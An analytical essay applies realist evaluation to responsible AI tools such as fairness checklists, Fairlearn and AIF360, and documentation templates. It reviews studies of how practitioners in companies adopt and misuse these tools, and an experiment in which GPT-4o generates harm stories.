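# Realist evaluation of responsible AI tools: what works, for whom and in which organisations

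## What realist evaluation asks and what responsible AI tools are

Realist evaluation is a method for studying social programmes, such as crime prevention schemes or courses for prisoners, by testing theories about how they produce their results and in which circumstances. Two British sociologists, Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley, set it out in their 1997 book *Realistic Evaluation*, and evaluators in health care, education and government have used it since. Responsible AI tools are checklists, software packages, documentation templates, audits and similar aids meant to help people deal with ethical problems in building or using artificial intelligence. More than two hundred exist, many of them free. The same tool may become part of ordinary work at one company and be forgotten within a year at another. Realist evaluation is a natural way to study such differences, because realists expect any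 programme to succeed in some places and fail in others, and they try to explain why.

### Why the same programme has different effects

*Realist Evaluation* (Pawson and Tilley, 2004) replaces the question of whether a programme works with "What works for whom in what circumstances and in what respects, and how?" Pawson and Tilley illustrate how programmes have their effects by comparing two measures against tooth decay. Fluoride in the water supply protects anyone who swallows it, whatever they think. A campaign for brushing twice a day depends on how people respond to it. Some welcome the advice, some forget it, some resent the lecture and some prefer sugar. Most social programmes resemble the campaign. As Pawson and Tilley put it, "it is not programmes that work but the resources they offer", and whether people use those resources depends on how they see their own situation.

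A programme's results depend as much on people's situations as on the people themselves. A prison course may teach its students well and still not reduce reoffending if they leave prison with no stable home and no employer will hire them.

This view of programmes goes with a generative view of causation. Evaluators commonly compare a group that received a programme with a similar group that did not, and credit the programme with any significant difference. Realists call this reasoning successionist because it infers a cause from the fact that one event regularly follows another. For Pawson and Tilley, a cause is something within the system that has the power to produce the change and does so when conditions allow. In the standard example, a spark makes gunpowder explode because of what the powder consists of, and only if the powder is dry and tightly packed. Someone who only counted sparks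 and explosions would find a loose correlation and could not reliably predict the next explosion.

TASO's *Realist Evaluation*, a briefing from a British centre for evidence on higher education, summarises the 1997 book's complaint that an experiment that controls for differences between groups strips out context, which would explain why a programme changes behaviour in one place and not in another. Losing that explanation causes problems when a government extends a successful pilot. The UK government's *Supplementary Guide* on realist evaluation, last updated in July 2025, describes programmes whose benefits fail to reappear in new areas, for reasons that are hard to identify because nobody knew how the pilot had worked.

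An average can also hide large differences between groups. Pawson and Tilley retell an evaluation by Stephen Duguid of a university course in Canadian prisons, which compared the share of students who stayed out of prison with the share a standard formula predicted for men of their background. Among the hardest cases (serious convictions, broken homes, no completed schooling), 69% of those admitted between the ages of 16 and 21 stayed out, against a prediction of 43%. The figures were 41% against 43% for men admitted between 22 and 25, and 89% against 47% for those admitted at 36 or older. A single number for "the effect of the course" would therefore have described hardly anyone on it. Duguid conjectured that the course sheltered the youngest from the macho culture of the prison wings and came to the oldest as a last chance, while men in their twenties had a criminal reputation to keep up.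 Pawson and Tilley rightly present these explanations as hypotheses still in development.

### Cameras in car parks

The best-known worked example is older than the book. Tilley (1993), in *Understanding Car Parks, Crime and CCTV*, studied closed-circuit television cameras that local schemes in six English towns and cities had installed to reduce car crime. A camera does not physically block a thief, so Tilley began by asking how one could make theft less likely. He listed nine possibilities, five of which are enough to show the logic.

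| How cameras might cut theft | What this needs | What pattern would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Capture: footage leads to arrests, and the thieves are gone | A few busy thieves behind most of the crime; pictures clear enough to identify them | Arrests account for much of the fall |
| Deterrence: thieves fear that someone is watching or recording | Thieves who know about the cameras and believe in them | Theft falls with few arrests, stays higher in blind spots, and creeps back if thieves learn that the risk is small |
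| Guards: an operator sends staff towards suspicious behaviour | Somebody at the screens and guards close by | Crimes that take time fall more than quick ones |
| Natural surveillance: drivers feel safer, use the car park more, and their coming and going puts thieves off | Spare spaces and turnover through the day | Use rises, and theft is lower at busy hours than at slack ones |
| Driver care: signs remind drivers to lock up and hide valuables | Drivers who were careless before | Cars in blind spots benefit like any others |

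Each row gives a different theory of how the same equipment works, and an evaluator can check the facts on which the theories differ. For example, natural surveillance can hardly work in a commuter car park that fills by half past eight and empties after five, because there is no room for more drivers and little movement in between. In a car park that few people use, the same mechanism might even raise the number of thefts while lowering the risk to each car.

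In the Albion Street car park in Hull, thefts of cars fell from 27 to 3 and thefts from cars from 38 to 9 between matching periods before and after the cameras were installed. Over the same periods, thefts of cars across the city centre fell by only 6%, and thefts from cars rose slightly. Daytime use of the car park rose from 98,663 to 107,064, which Tilley judged too small an increase for natural surveillance to explain the drop. In Lewisham the pictures were so poor that a viewer could barely recognise anyone, and the cameras had led to no arrests in eighteen months, yet recorded car crimes fell from 24 to 6. In Bradford thefts from cars fell by 68%, also without an arrest. Catching offenders, perhaps the most obvious way security cameras could work, therefore cannot have been what reduced theft in these places.

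Deterrence fits the evidence better. At a leisure centre in the Wolverhampton scheme, the single camera watched the car park during opening hours and the roof of the building afterwards. Among offences with a known time, the proportion that took place before 8 p.m. fell from 17 of 22 before installation to 5 of 13 after it. Thieves seem to have noticed where the camera was pointing. In Hartlepool, the advantage of the car parks with cameras shrank over time, as we would expect if thieves gradually learned how little risk they ran.

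Realists use the term retroduction for reasoning back from an observed pattern to the mechanism that could have produced it. Its conclusions here are limited because the numbers are small and the cameras were not the only change. Bradford had also improved its lighting and painted the walls, and Hartlepool had introduced parking charges six months before the cameras. Tilley had to work with figures that local staff had collected for other purposes, and he admitted that he could not tell which mechanism was responsible in Hull. He also relied on comparisons with places that had no cameras to show that there was a fall to explain, so the realist method builds on the older kind of evidence rather than replacing it. Ruling out capture still matters in practice, because a council that believes in capture will pay for sharper pictures, while one that believes in deterrence can manage with modest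 equipment, provided it puts up signs, advertises its successes and renews the publicity when thieves stop worrying.

Phillips, in *A Review of CCTV Evaluations*, used Tilley's framework to sort the wider research and concluded that cameras can deter property crime, but that results are more mixed for offences against people and public order. Gill and Turbin, in *Evaluating "Realistic Evaluation"*, tested the method in two clothes shops in Leeds and Sheffield. One mechanism they proposed would increase theft, because staff who trusted the cameras might stop watching customers. Their interviews suggested instead that staff came to use the monitors to watch suspicious visitors. But Gill and Turbin had no direct measure of vigilance, and they found it much easier to propose such a mechanism than to collect the data to confirm it.

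### Context, mechanism, outcome

A **programme theory** explains how a programme is supposed to bring about its results, and a realist one has to name the mechanisms and the conditions they need. **Context** means the existing conditions that affect whether a programme's mechanisms operate. Pawson and Tilley warn against confusing it with locality, so "a car park with spare spaces and steady turnover" describes a context, while "Hull" only names a place. A **mechanism** is what the programme offers people together with how they reason about it and respond. An **outcome** is any result, intended or not, and realists look for a pattern of outcomes across groups, places and times rather than a single pass or fail.

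Evaluators combine context, mechanism and outcome into a testable statement called a context-mechanism-outcome configuration. BetterEvaluation's *Realist evaluation*, a guide for practitioners, gives it roughly this form: in this context, that mechanism operated for these people and led to these outcomes. Pawson and Tilley shorten this to context + mechanism = outcome, though the plus sign doesn't mean numerical addition.

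"Mechanism" has proved the hardest of these words to use. In one version of the gunpowder example, the mechanism is the chemical composition of the powder, but in the *Supplementary Guide* it is the spark. *What's in a mechanism?* (Dalkin, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2015) describes the same difficulty in an evaluation of a programme for patients in their last year of life at 14 general practices in Britain. The programme included a register that helped staff to plan these patients' care. All 14 practices registered fewer patients with other illnesses than patients with cancer, and the team could not decide which part of the situation was context and which was mechanism. The context might have been the illness, the care homes where many of these patients lived, or the awkwardness of the register itself.

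Their solution was to split the mechanism in two and put the context between the halves:

M (resources) + C → M (reasoning) = O

Resources are what the programme introduces, here the register. The context is what was already there, in this case older patients whose illnesses follow an unpredictable course of sharp declines and recoveries, whereas cancer tends to progress more steadily. Reasoning is what people in that context think and feel in response to the resource. Doctors and nurses grew anxious about declaring that a patient was dying when the patient might well rally. The outcome was that they registered fewer of these patients. Dalkin and colleagues present the formula as an aid to Pawson and Tilley's original idea and insist that resources and reasoning always come as a pair.

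They add that reasoning usually varies by degree, like a light on a dimmer. A nurse can be slightly or extremely reluctant to fill in a form, and an evaluator who records only "mechanism present" or "mechanism absent" will miss most of that variation.

The register is a documentation tool, and the same staff in the same practices used it readily for one kind of patient and hesitantly for another. Uneven use may therefore have to be explained by differences between tasks within one organisation as well as between organisations.

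### What counts as a responsible AI tool

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, define these tools as interventions that help AI practitioners and others address ethical issues when they develop and deploy AI systems. They place such tools between statements of principle, such as a company's commitment to fairness, which are too abstract for an engineer to apply, and bare formulas, such as a mathematical definition of fairness, which take considerable expertise to use. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, similarly distinguish frameworks, which set out what an organisation should aim for and why, from tools, which give concrete steps for achieving it.

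The main types of tool involve quite different work. A checklist gives a team questions to answer at set points in a project; researchers at Microsoft published one on fairness in 2020. A software toolkit runs calculations on a model. Fairlearn, an open-source package, shows whether a model makes more mistakes about one group of people than about another. Two common documentation templates are datasheets and model cards. A datasheet records where training data came from, how people collected it and what it is suitable for. A model card does much the same for a finished model, including how well it performs for different groups. In an impact assessment, an organisation works through the likely harms of a system before using it, as Canadian federal departments do with a government questionnaire for automated decisions. In an audit, someone examines the system and reports on it, sometimes because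 the law requires it, as New York City's does for employers that use certain automated hiring tools. Berman and colleagues also count workshop guides and methods for involving affected communities in design as tools.

In Pawson and Tilley's terms, nearly all of these tools are like the toothbrushing campaign, because they work only if people respond to them. A template serves its purpose only if someone fills it in and the answers change a decision. Even Fairlearn, whose calculations don't depend on the user's opinions, needs a team to act. The package measures gaps between groups and includes algorithms for reducing them, but a team has to decide to run those algorithms and deploy the adjusted model.

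It is often unclear who is supposed to act on a responsible AI tool. Kuehnert and colleagues sorted 226 tools by intended user and stage of work. Most were for designers and developers who were collecting data, building the model or testing it. Far fewer were for managers, the people who put a finished system into service or those it affects, and few dealt with the early decision whether to build the system at all. A tool's intended user therefore partly answers the realist question "for whom" before any evaluation begins, since a tool for developers offers little to an organisation that buys its AI ready-made.

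### Adoption, quality of use and effect

Saying that a tool has worked can mean at least three things. **Adoption** is regular use in ordinary work, not a single trial or a mention in a policy document. **Quality of use** is how seriously and competently people use the tool. The **effect on the AI system** is any change that this use causes in the system or in how people apply it. Pawson and Tilley distinguish outcomes in a similar way for a scheme that gives away smoke alarms. They would count how many households install the alarm properly and how many keep it working, as well as deaths and injuries by fire, because the installation and upkeep counts show how and for whom the scheme is effective.

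AI researchers usually distinguish a tool's usability from its effectiveness. Berman and colleagues define usability as the ease with which particular groups can put a tool into practice, and effectiveness as the extent to which its use causes the desired result in a given setting. One of their examples is dataset documentation, which may aim to make AI development more transparent, make misuse of data less likely and hold people to account for their decisions. Counting completed forms would not show whether the documentation achieves any of these aims. To show that it is effective, an evaluator would have to link its use in a particular firm to some measurable change, such as teams training fewer models on unsuitable data.

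Suppose a company requires a datasheet for every dataset, and after a year every dataset has one. In one team, the engineers fill in the form before training starts, and a colleague with the power to stop the project reads it. The colleague asks about missing groups, and the engineers go back to collect more data. In another team, the form is due on the day of release and nobody reads it, so the engineers copy the answers from the previous project. Both teams have the same resource, but the context differs because only the first team completes the form early and has a reader with authority. The engineers reason differently about what the form is for, and only the first team's model changes. The second team is practising symbolic compliance, going through the motions for the sake of appearance, which head office could not detect by counting forms.

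Although the example is invented, the gap it illustrates is real. Berman and colleagues cite research by Metcalf and others showing that firms can use algorithmic impact assessments, which are meant to reveal a system's risks, to serve their own interests. A firm that did this would score well on a measure of adoption.

Evidence about the effects of responsible AI tools is scarce. Berman and colleagues examined 37 publications that discuss evaluations of 27 tools, and found mostly small qualitative studies of usability in laboratory settings. Only 36.3% of the 226 tools that Kuehnert and colleagues reviewed came with any sign that their makers had checked usability or effectiveness. That figure overstates how much testing was done, because the reviewers counted even a hypothetical case study as a check. They fear that untested tools give organisations a false sense of assurance.

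More is known about the people who use these tools. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners in companies. It reports that toolkits, guidelines, documentation and policies have become more common, but many still fit poorly with particular products and with teams' daily work. Of those studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Around 80% included participants from the United States, and only nine included any from Asia.

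Interviews are a good way to learn how people reason about a tool and what stands in their way, so these studies describe contexts and the reasoning part of mechanisms in detail. But interviews are a poor way to find out whether an AI system treats anyone better because of the tool. The *Supplementary Guide* lists a lack of outcome data among the conditions in which realist evaluation may not be appropriate. Researchers have outcome data on adoption and some on quality of use, but they have little on effects on AI systems, and a well-argued mechanism cannot substitute for that data.

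## Fairness checklists and software toolkits in technology companies

The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues covers 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the studies from before 2022, most people who built AI systems for technology companies had never used a fairness checklist or toolkit, and some had never heard of one. Since 2023, researchers have met many who use these tools in their ordinary work. The best-known tools are the same in both periods, so the difference would have to come from the companies, the people in them, or how researchers chose whom to interview.

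Few people in the earlier studies did any fairness testing, meaning checks on whether a system treats some groups worse than others. Those who did had often come across a bias by accident or were acting on their own initiative. Some employers told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias. The later studies describe in-house testing procedures, jobs devoted to responsible AI, and teams that think about bias when they first define a problem. According to the review, *From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024) found that testing had become habitual for some developers, especially where employers helped them learn to use toolkits. The review reports these findings as themes and does not give the share of companies or practitioners that used any tool in either period.

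### A checklist that teams have to adapt

Checklists have a mixed record in other fields. Flight crews misused their checklists in several airline crashes in the 1980s, and researchers later found that aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists and that airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots missed critical actions because they skipped items that seemed to repeat other checks or ran several together. Surgeons at first refused to use checklists. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) took this history as a warning that AI teams might misuse or ignore a list they had no part in writing.

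They therefore designed one with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They began with 14 interviews about how people dealt with unfairness and what they would want from a checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues drafted a list for six stages of a project, from imagining the system's purpose to changing it after launch, with six to fourteen items for each stage. In the first of two rounds of workshops, participants marked the items that would be especially easy or hard for their team and added suggestions. In the second round, they discussed storyboards of how a company might introduce the list. In one, a product manager adapts the list, shares it with the team and makes sure people use it.

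Participants said that fairness work usually depended on committed individuals who improvised the process. They thought a checklist could make this work a regular procedure and strengthen those individuals' position, but only if it fitted the team's existing workflow and the company's culture supported it.

These were expectations, since the list was still being written. The 2026 review cites the study as evidence that companies rarely built fairness checklists into daily work. That is probably true, but the study doesn't show that anyone had been offered a checklist and ignored it. For a realist, turning a tool down reveals something about how people reason in their situation, but people who were never offered the tool had no resource to respond to.

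Teams need a good deal of judgement to use the finished list. Under one item, a team tests the system with a varied group of users even if it has already met its own fairness criteria, because those criteria may not cover every harm. Under the next, the team fixes whatever problems it finds, or records why it can't and considers stopping. In a note in the *AI Fairness Checklist*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues warn that looking at race, gender and age one at a time can hide harm to people who belong to several groups at once. Taking such items seriously might well make a team miss a release date.

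Four years later, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, studied what it takes to fit the same checklist to a particular product. They asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations how they would relate it to their past projects. A general checklist refers to "stakeholders" and "fairness criteria", so a machine translation team, for example, has to decide who its stakeholders are, which criteria make sense for translated text, and who will do the checking and when. Sociologists call this articulation work, meaning the planning, persuading and coordinating that makes other work possible. Madaio, Chen and colleagues found that co-workers and employers undervalued it.

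Adapting the checklist could also help a team agree on priorities and find a shared language for talking about fairness. It gave people a chance to argue about which values the system should serve and who owned the process. A team that skips this work can miss important issues, as in a case the study cites from earlier research. A team had filled in a documentation template for one dataset, then edited and reused it for a second dataset that seemed similar. The new version left out sections that were highly relevant to the second dataset because an earlier version had left them out.

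This study is informative about what adaptation involves, but it is weak evidence that companies have taken up fairness checklists. Of the 13 participants, three had used this checklist before, one had used a different list on data ethics, two had used only checklists about sales and technical planning, and seven had used none. The 2026 review presents the study as a notable shift from the findings of 2020, but the participants' experience makes the shift look smaller.

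### Toolkits that are easy to run and easy to misread

Fairlearn began at Microsoft Research, and an open-source community now maintains it. IBM's counterpart, AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), offers more than 71 measures of bias and nine algorithms for reducing it. IBM recommends AIF360 only for systems that allocate something or assess risk, and only where the protected characteristics are well defined.

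Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched 11 practitioners try both. All had met fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit. Before the session, each built a model from the records of about 650 Portuguese secondary school students to predict which of them needed extra tutoring. In an hour-long interview, they explored the two toolkits, chose one and applied it to their model while thinking aloud.

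Nine of the 11 participants assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by deleting or ignoring sensitive features. This often fails because other facts about a student can stand in for the missing one, which none of the seven considered. Seven participants had set out to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to sorting students into categories once they saw that both toolkits handled categories better. One participant objected that the type of problem "should not be dependent on the functionality of the toolkits". When writing code, most participants pasted in examples from the tutorials, and only one tried to reason about what the choice of measure would imply.

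The time limit may have encouraged such shortcuts, but participants said they would do the same at work. In an accompanying online survey, 14 of 24 respondents agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. Of the 31 people who answered a question about their organisation's process for fairness, five said that it had a defined one, 15 said that it had none and 11 were not sure. Twenty-two of 24 respondents said that demand from stakeholders was important in deciding whether they tested for fairness. The sample was small and self-selected, and only 21 of the 71 people who started the survey finished it.

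*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) compared people with and without experience of the tools. Of the 30 participants, 20 had already used Fairlearn or AIF360. The other ten first worked on a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, then took a tutorial on one of the toolkits, and then worked on a similar task about the use of medical services. They did not naturally think about fairness before the tutorial, but afterwards they began to discuss whether their model's outputs might be unfair and how to balance fairness against accuracy. The toolkit may not fully explain this change, since one participant attributed it to the whole discussion with the interviewer.

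Most worryingly, 12 of the study's 30 participants ran every fairness measure in the toolkit without considering what each one meant or whether it suited the case, and declared the model satisfactory if certain values came out well. This is a mistake because the measures express different ideas of fairness. One compares how often each group gets a favourable prediction, while another makes the same comparison only among people who turn out to merit one. A model can pass the first and fail the second, so anyone who runs them all and picks the best results can make a poor model look fair. The 12 included six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine participants with some experience and two of the 11 with the most.

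Which toolkit people used made no notable difference to how they thought about harm, so the software's design is unlikely to explain why some participants used it thoughtfully and others did not. People who had discussed fairness with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines chose measures to suit the case. Participants also described employers who set no requirements about harm, allowed no time for it and left it unclear who was responsible. Some did fairness work as volunteers. Many said that whoever commissioned a model had the final say on whether to deploy it. Balayn and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish which of these factors caused the differences. Their emphasis on employers fits earlier research by Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021), who note in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* that organisational factors account for some of the gaps between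 how designers intend fairness tools to work and how teams use them.

### How much has changed since 2022

The study by Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues admitted only people who had never used a toolkit, so it can't show that practitioners knew little about toolkits before 2022, as the 2026 review cites it to do. The results were presented in June 2022. Balayn and colleagues recruited for their study between April and June that year, partly through the toolkits' official Discord and Slack channels, and 20 of their 30 participants were toolkit users. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues had none among their 11 because the two teams had looked for different people. Some engineers were clearly using the software already, since the Slack channel for AIF360 had 1,220 members and engineers mainly used it to ask for help with errors.

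The same difficulty affects the comparison more widely. In many of the earlier studies, researchers introduced people to a tool and asked for their opinion. Some later studies recruited fairness specialists, who are far more likely than the average developer to use a toolkit regularly. Companies now employ such specialists, which is a real change, but interviews with them can't show what everyone else does. Volunteers may also be unusually well disposed towards the tools. Balayn and colleagues did not pay their participants, most of whom took part to learn about algorithmic harms or to help science. An invitation appeared on Fairlearn's Discord channel, where someone who had given up on the toolkit after a week would have had little reason to be.

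The reviewers, too, have ties to the work they reviewed. Five of the nine work at Microsoft Research, where Fairlearn began, and each of the four main studies described above has at least one of the reviewers as an author. They started their search from 45 papers they already knew, and all nine had published studies that qualified for inclusion. They nonetheless reported a lack of organisational support in more than 120 of the 161 studies, and in more than 100 they found complaints that tools and guidelines are too abstract for real projects. The review's claim that adoption has grown still needs checking by people who did not help to make the tools.

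The best evidence of change over time comes from Emmanuelle Vaast, who interviewed 26 AI practitioners in 2020 and the same 26 again in 2023. They perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue. A change in who was interviewed cannot explain that result, but it concerns attitudes, not the use of tools. Many later studies by separate teams describe specialist jobs, internal policies and regular testing, so adoption has probably risen as well, though nobody knows by how much.

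There is less evidence that people use the tools better. The review cites work as recent as 2025 in which practitioners could not tell one fairness measure from another. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) recommends mandatory training, partly because some practitioners confuse a fair model with an accurate one. *Harmful Impacts of ML*, based on 30 interviews with developers, reports that their concerns and practices follow no common standard.

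The systems have also changed. Most of the 161 studies concern models that predict or classify, which standard fairness toolkits suit, but these toolkits give little help with a chatbot that insults users or makes up facts. A company could therefore use Fairlearn carefully on its credit model and have nothing comparable for its customer service chatbot.

### Start-ups, large firms and regulated firms

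According to the 2026 review, start-ups find it harder than large technology companies to support responsible AI work. In a 2021 study by Keeley Crockett and others, people in small businesses and start-ups saw the value of checking their models for bias, but could do little of it because they were struggling to survive and developing quickly. Large companies more often had a dedicated team. If people in both settings value the checks, attitudes alone can't explain why only some carry them out.

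Most of the research the review cites on start-ups dates from 2020 to 2022, so it can't show whether they shared in any later rise. Large organisations don't necessarily use toolkits either. At least eight of the 11 toolkit newcomers in the study by Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues worked for organisations with 5,000 employees or more. Responsible AI teams often depend on schedules and budgets that product teams set. Some participants in studies from 2024 and 2025 said such deadlines had reduced their bias testing to surface checks. Others met resistance from leaders when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

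"Start-up" is therefore a poor description of a context, for the same reason that Pawson and Tilley would not accept "Hull" as one. A tool's success seems to depend on staff having time to use it and the company having the resources to act on the results. Start-ups are usually short of both, but a product team in a very large company may be no better off in the month before a release.

Regulation gives staff an argument that managers take seriously. The review describes practitioners who presented responsible AI work as a condition of operating in a regulated market rather than an ethical extra. This argument worked best in companies whose legal and compliance departments already had influence. Even before the European Union's AI Act was in force, the prospect of it helped persuade companies to write internal policies and pay for specialist staff.

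The review also covered studies of finance, human resources and health care, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied. Organisations there often made fairness testing a formal requirement to signal their commitment, but rarely provided systematic support or people with the right expertise, so the testing remained improvised. This evidence, too, comes from 2020 to 2022. In more recent studies of health care and finance, staff more often had explicit responsibility for making models explainable, which suggests some improvement, though explainability is a different task from fairness testing.

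The review compares this behaviour with how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law, which the sociologist Lauren Edelman has studied. Employers set up procedures that courts accepted as evidence of diligence, even where treatment of staff had not changed. Companies could use a fairness toolkit in the same way, in which case regulation would increase both adoption and symbolic compliance.

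In each of these comparisons, the organisations differ in several ways at once. A bank is regulated, but it is also likely to be large and to have an established compliance department and a reputation to protect. A start-up may have none of these characteristics. To separate their effects, researchers would need to study, for example, small firms under strict regulation and large firms under little regulation.

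### Three configurations

The studies suggest at least three context-mechanism-outcome configurations. None of the researchers set out to test them, so each combines findings with guesswork.

| Configuration | What the studies show | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Where managers back delay, a checklist gives staff permission to raise a concern, and the team fixes or postpones the system. | Practitioners in the study by Madaio, Stark and colleagues expected a checklist to strengthen individual advocates if company culture supported it. Leaders often resist work that delays a launch. | That staff feel this permission when they use the list; that backing for delay is the part of the culture that matters; that any system changes as a result. |
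| Where people have little time or training and nobody questions their results, a toolkit's ready-made measures make the matter feel settled, and they call a model fair on weak grounds. | Most newcomers copied example code, and 12 of the 30 participants in the study by Balayn and colleagues ran every measure uncritically. Practitioners report time pressure at work. | That time pressure and the absence of challenge cause this behaviour in companies. Both studies observed people working on tasks that researchers had set. |
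| Where a firm expects scrutiny from regulators and its compliance department has influence, managers see a tool as protection and require it, but use stays superficial unless they also provide time and expertise. | Staff win support by pointing to regulation. Some organisations in regulated sectors have required fairness testing without supporting it. | That the same firm would do less without regulation; that time and expertise would be enough to make its use serious. |

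The first configuration is the most attractive and has the weakest support. Companies whose managers tolerate delay may be the ones that adopt checklists, and their staff might have spoken up anyway. The checklist would then be a sign of a supportive culture and have no effect of its own. A study could test this by following teams that receive the same checklist under different managers. If staff raised more concerns even where managers refused all delay, the configuration would be wrong that permission to speak up depends on managers' backing. If they raised more only under supportive managers, the configuration would be somewhat more credible. An evaluator would still need to check whether the concerns led to changes in the system, which neither checklist study measured.

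Ignorance is a simpler explanation for the second. Uncritical use was less common among experienced people, as we would expect if newcomers did not know what the measures meant. Training would then solve most of the problem, whatever the deadline. The case for time pressure would be stronger if experienced staff also ran every measure when a release was close, but nobody has checked whether they do. The same software can also have the opposite effect. One participant in the study by Balayn and colleagues thought the toolkits' greatest benefit was to make practitioners realise how difficult fairness is. A long menu of measures evidently reassures some people and unsettles others, and an evaluator would want to know why.

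Lack of money is the obvious alternative explanation to the third configuration, because start-ups cannot easily afford tools and specialists. It explains much of the gap between small and large firms, but it is a weaker explanation for organisations that make fairness testing compulsory and then assign nobody who knows how to do it, since some of them could presumably pay for an expert. Their behaviour makes more sense if managers want the requirement mainly as something to show a regulator. However, the evidence on this point comes from a handful of early studies, and the managers' motives are still a guess.

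## Who inside a company uses the tools and who does not

People within one company are easier to compare than people at a bank and a start-up, because they share an employer, policies and templates. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) make this comparison in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, a study of responsible AI (RAI) at a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt RAI processes. They joined the organisation and originally planned to improve its templates, checklists and audits. They came to think that better tools would not help much, because many of the intended users saw no reason to use them.

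### Templates that data scientists ignored

Between April and November 2023, the researchers sat in on three meetings of the governance team, which ran the RAI programme, and eight meetings of project teams. They also watched four one-to-one working sessions between a governance team member and a data scientist. They interviewed two governance staff and three data scientists, and talked informally with two developers. The organisation did not allow recording, so the findings are based on notes from about 22 hours of observation.

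Governance staff broke the templates down into steps, trained and coached data scientists, and checked on their progress. Even so, responsible AI came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings they attended. One data scientist skipped the fairness and validation sections of a system design template and traced only the data sources she needed for her immediate task. Another team filled in its templates retrospectively, solely to show clients that it had complied.

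The data scientists often could not see what the templates had to do with their work, and client deadlines seemed more pressing. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if she had to. Another practitioner immediately said there were no concerns when the researchers asked about possible ones in a project. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people have learned from news coverage to equate RAI with bias over race and gender, so they see a project that involves neither as exempt, even if it raises privacy or safety concerns. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

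In the study, people who already want to promote responsible AI are called "champions" and everyone else "non-champions". In realist terms, both groups had the same resource and reasoned about it differently. But people with the same employer may work in different contexts. Promoting responsible AI was the governance staff's job, while the data scientists had clients waiting and apparently faced no consequences for skipping a section. The data scientists' indifference may have been a sensible response to what their managers rewarded.

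Other research gives some support to this reading. In several studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues, practitioners said their co-workers avoided RAI work because it came with too little time and staff, and chose better-resourced projects instead. The review also cites recent studies in which some practitioners kept up the laborious work of documentation because doing it well counted towards their performance targets. A company might therefore get careful documentation from people who still think RAI is someone else's job.

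### Stories about the user's own project

Nahar and colleagues tried to change people's minds instead. They drew on a theory of adult learning that says people revise deep assumptions when they reflect on something that contradicts them. Well-known scandals no longer had this effect on the data scientists, so the researchers built a program that writes short, alarming stories about the user's own AI system. They call these "sticky stories", after *Made to Stick*, a book about memorable messages. Each story should be concrete, severe, surprising and relevant, and together they should cover diverse people and harms.

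In one example, maintenance software for an office building learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and postpones its repairs. The lift breaks down during the annual shareholders' meeting, trapping David, the only employee who depends on it, for hours. An investigation finds the same neglect in dozens of other buildings.

To get such a story, users describe their system, its purpose and a typical use. The program, which runs mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, pairs types of harm with people the system could affect, including some whom developers tend to overlook, such as producers whose income depends on which films a recommender shows. It drafts a story for each pair, then writes new versions using the first drafts as examples of what to avoid. It groups the stories into clusters and samples from the smallest ones to find unusual cases. Finally, it adds concrete detail and presents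 the two most severe stories.

The researchers compared 120 of these stories with 120 that the same model wrote from a single plain instruction. GPT-4o also rated the stories, and humans checked a sample. The model rated 78% of the sticky stories as surprising, compared with 35% of the baseline ones, but 89% as relevant, compared with 98%. The lower relevance could matter because irrelevance was the data scientists' main complaint about RAI.

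### Testing the stories

The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners recruited through LinkedIn, Twitter and a Slack community for data scientists, not through the partner organisation. To avoid attracting only enthusiasts, they advertised a study of machine learning evaluation in general and screened out people who expressed a strong interest in responsible AI. Even so, five of the 29 turned out to be champions.

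In a session of about an hour, each participant looked for possible harms in their own project, using two parts of Microsoft's RAI assessment template. One part concerns who gets resources and opportunities, and the other output that stereotypes, demeans or erases people. Everyone did the first task without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned them to read either sticky or baseline stories, and asked them to think aloud throughout.

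| Average per person | Baseline group | Sticky group |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first task, then second | 7.5 minutes, then 8.3 | 5.4 minutes, then 16.6 |
| Harms listed in first task, then second | 1.46, then 1.31 | 1.31, then 2.31 |
| Categories of harm in first task, then new ones in second | 1.23, then 0.31 | 0.81, then 1.38 |

On the second task, the sticky group took twice as long as the baseline group. This difference is too large to attribute to chance, even after adjusting for how long people took on the first task. The paper's introduction gives the difference as ten times, which is inconsistent with the paper's own figures.

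The result for categories is also statistically strong, but the difference is smaller than it first appears. The sticky group found about four and a half times as many new categories, partly because it had found fewer to begin with. Over both tasks, its members named about 2.2 categories each, against 1.5 in the baseline group. Some of the extra variety may also have come directly from the stories, because the researchers generated them from a list of harm types that drew on the same classification they later used to count participants' answers.

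### Whether people's reasoning changed

Time on a task is a poor measure of reasoning. Participants could ask for up to three more stories, and one spent 31 minutes working through five. Some of the extra time was spent reading, and some may have been due to confusion.

People's comments as they worked are better evidence. Nine people who read sticky stories connected a story to past incidents or wider systems, compared with four in the baseline group, and only sticky-story readers questioned their own assumptions. Of the 17 people who expressed surprise or enthusiasm, 15 had read sticky stories, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers designed those stories to surprise.

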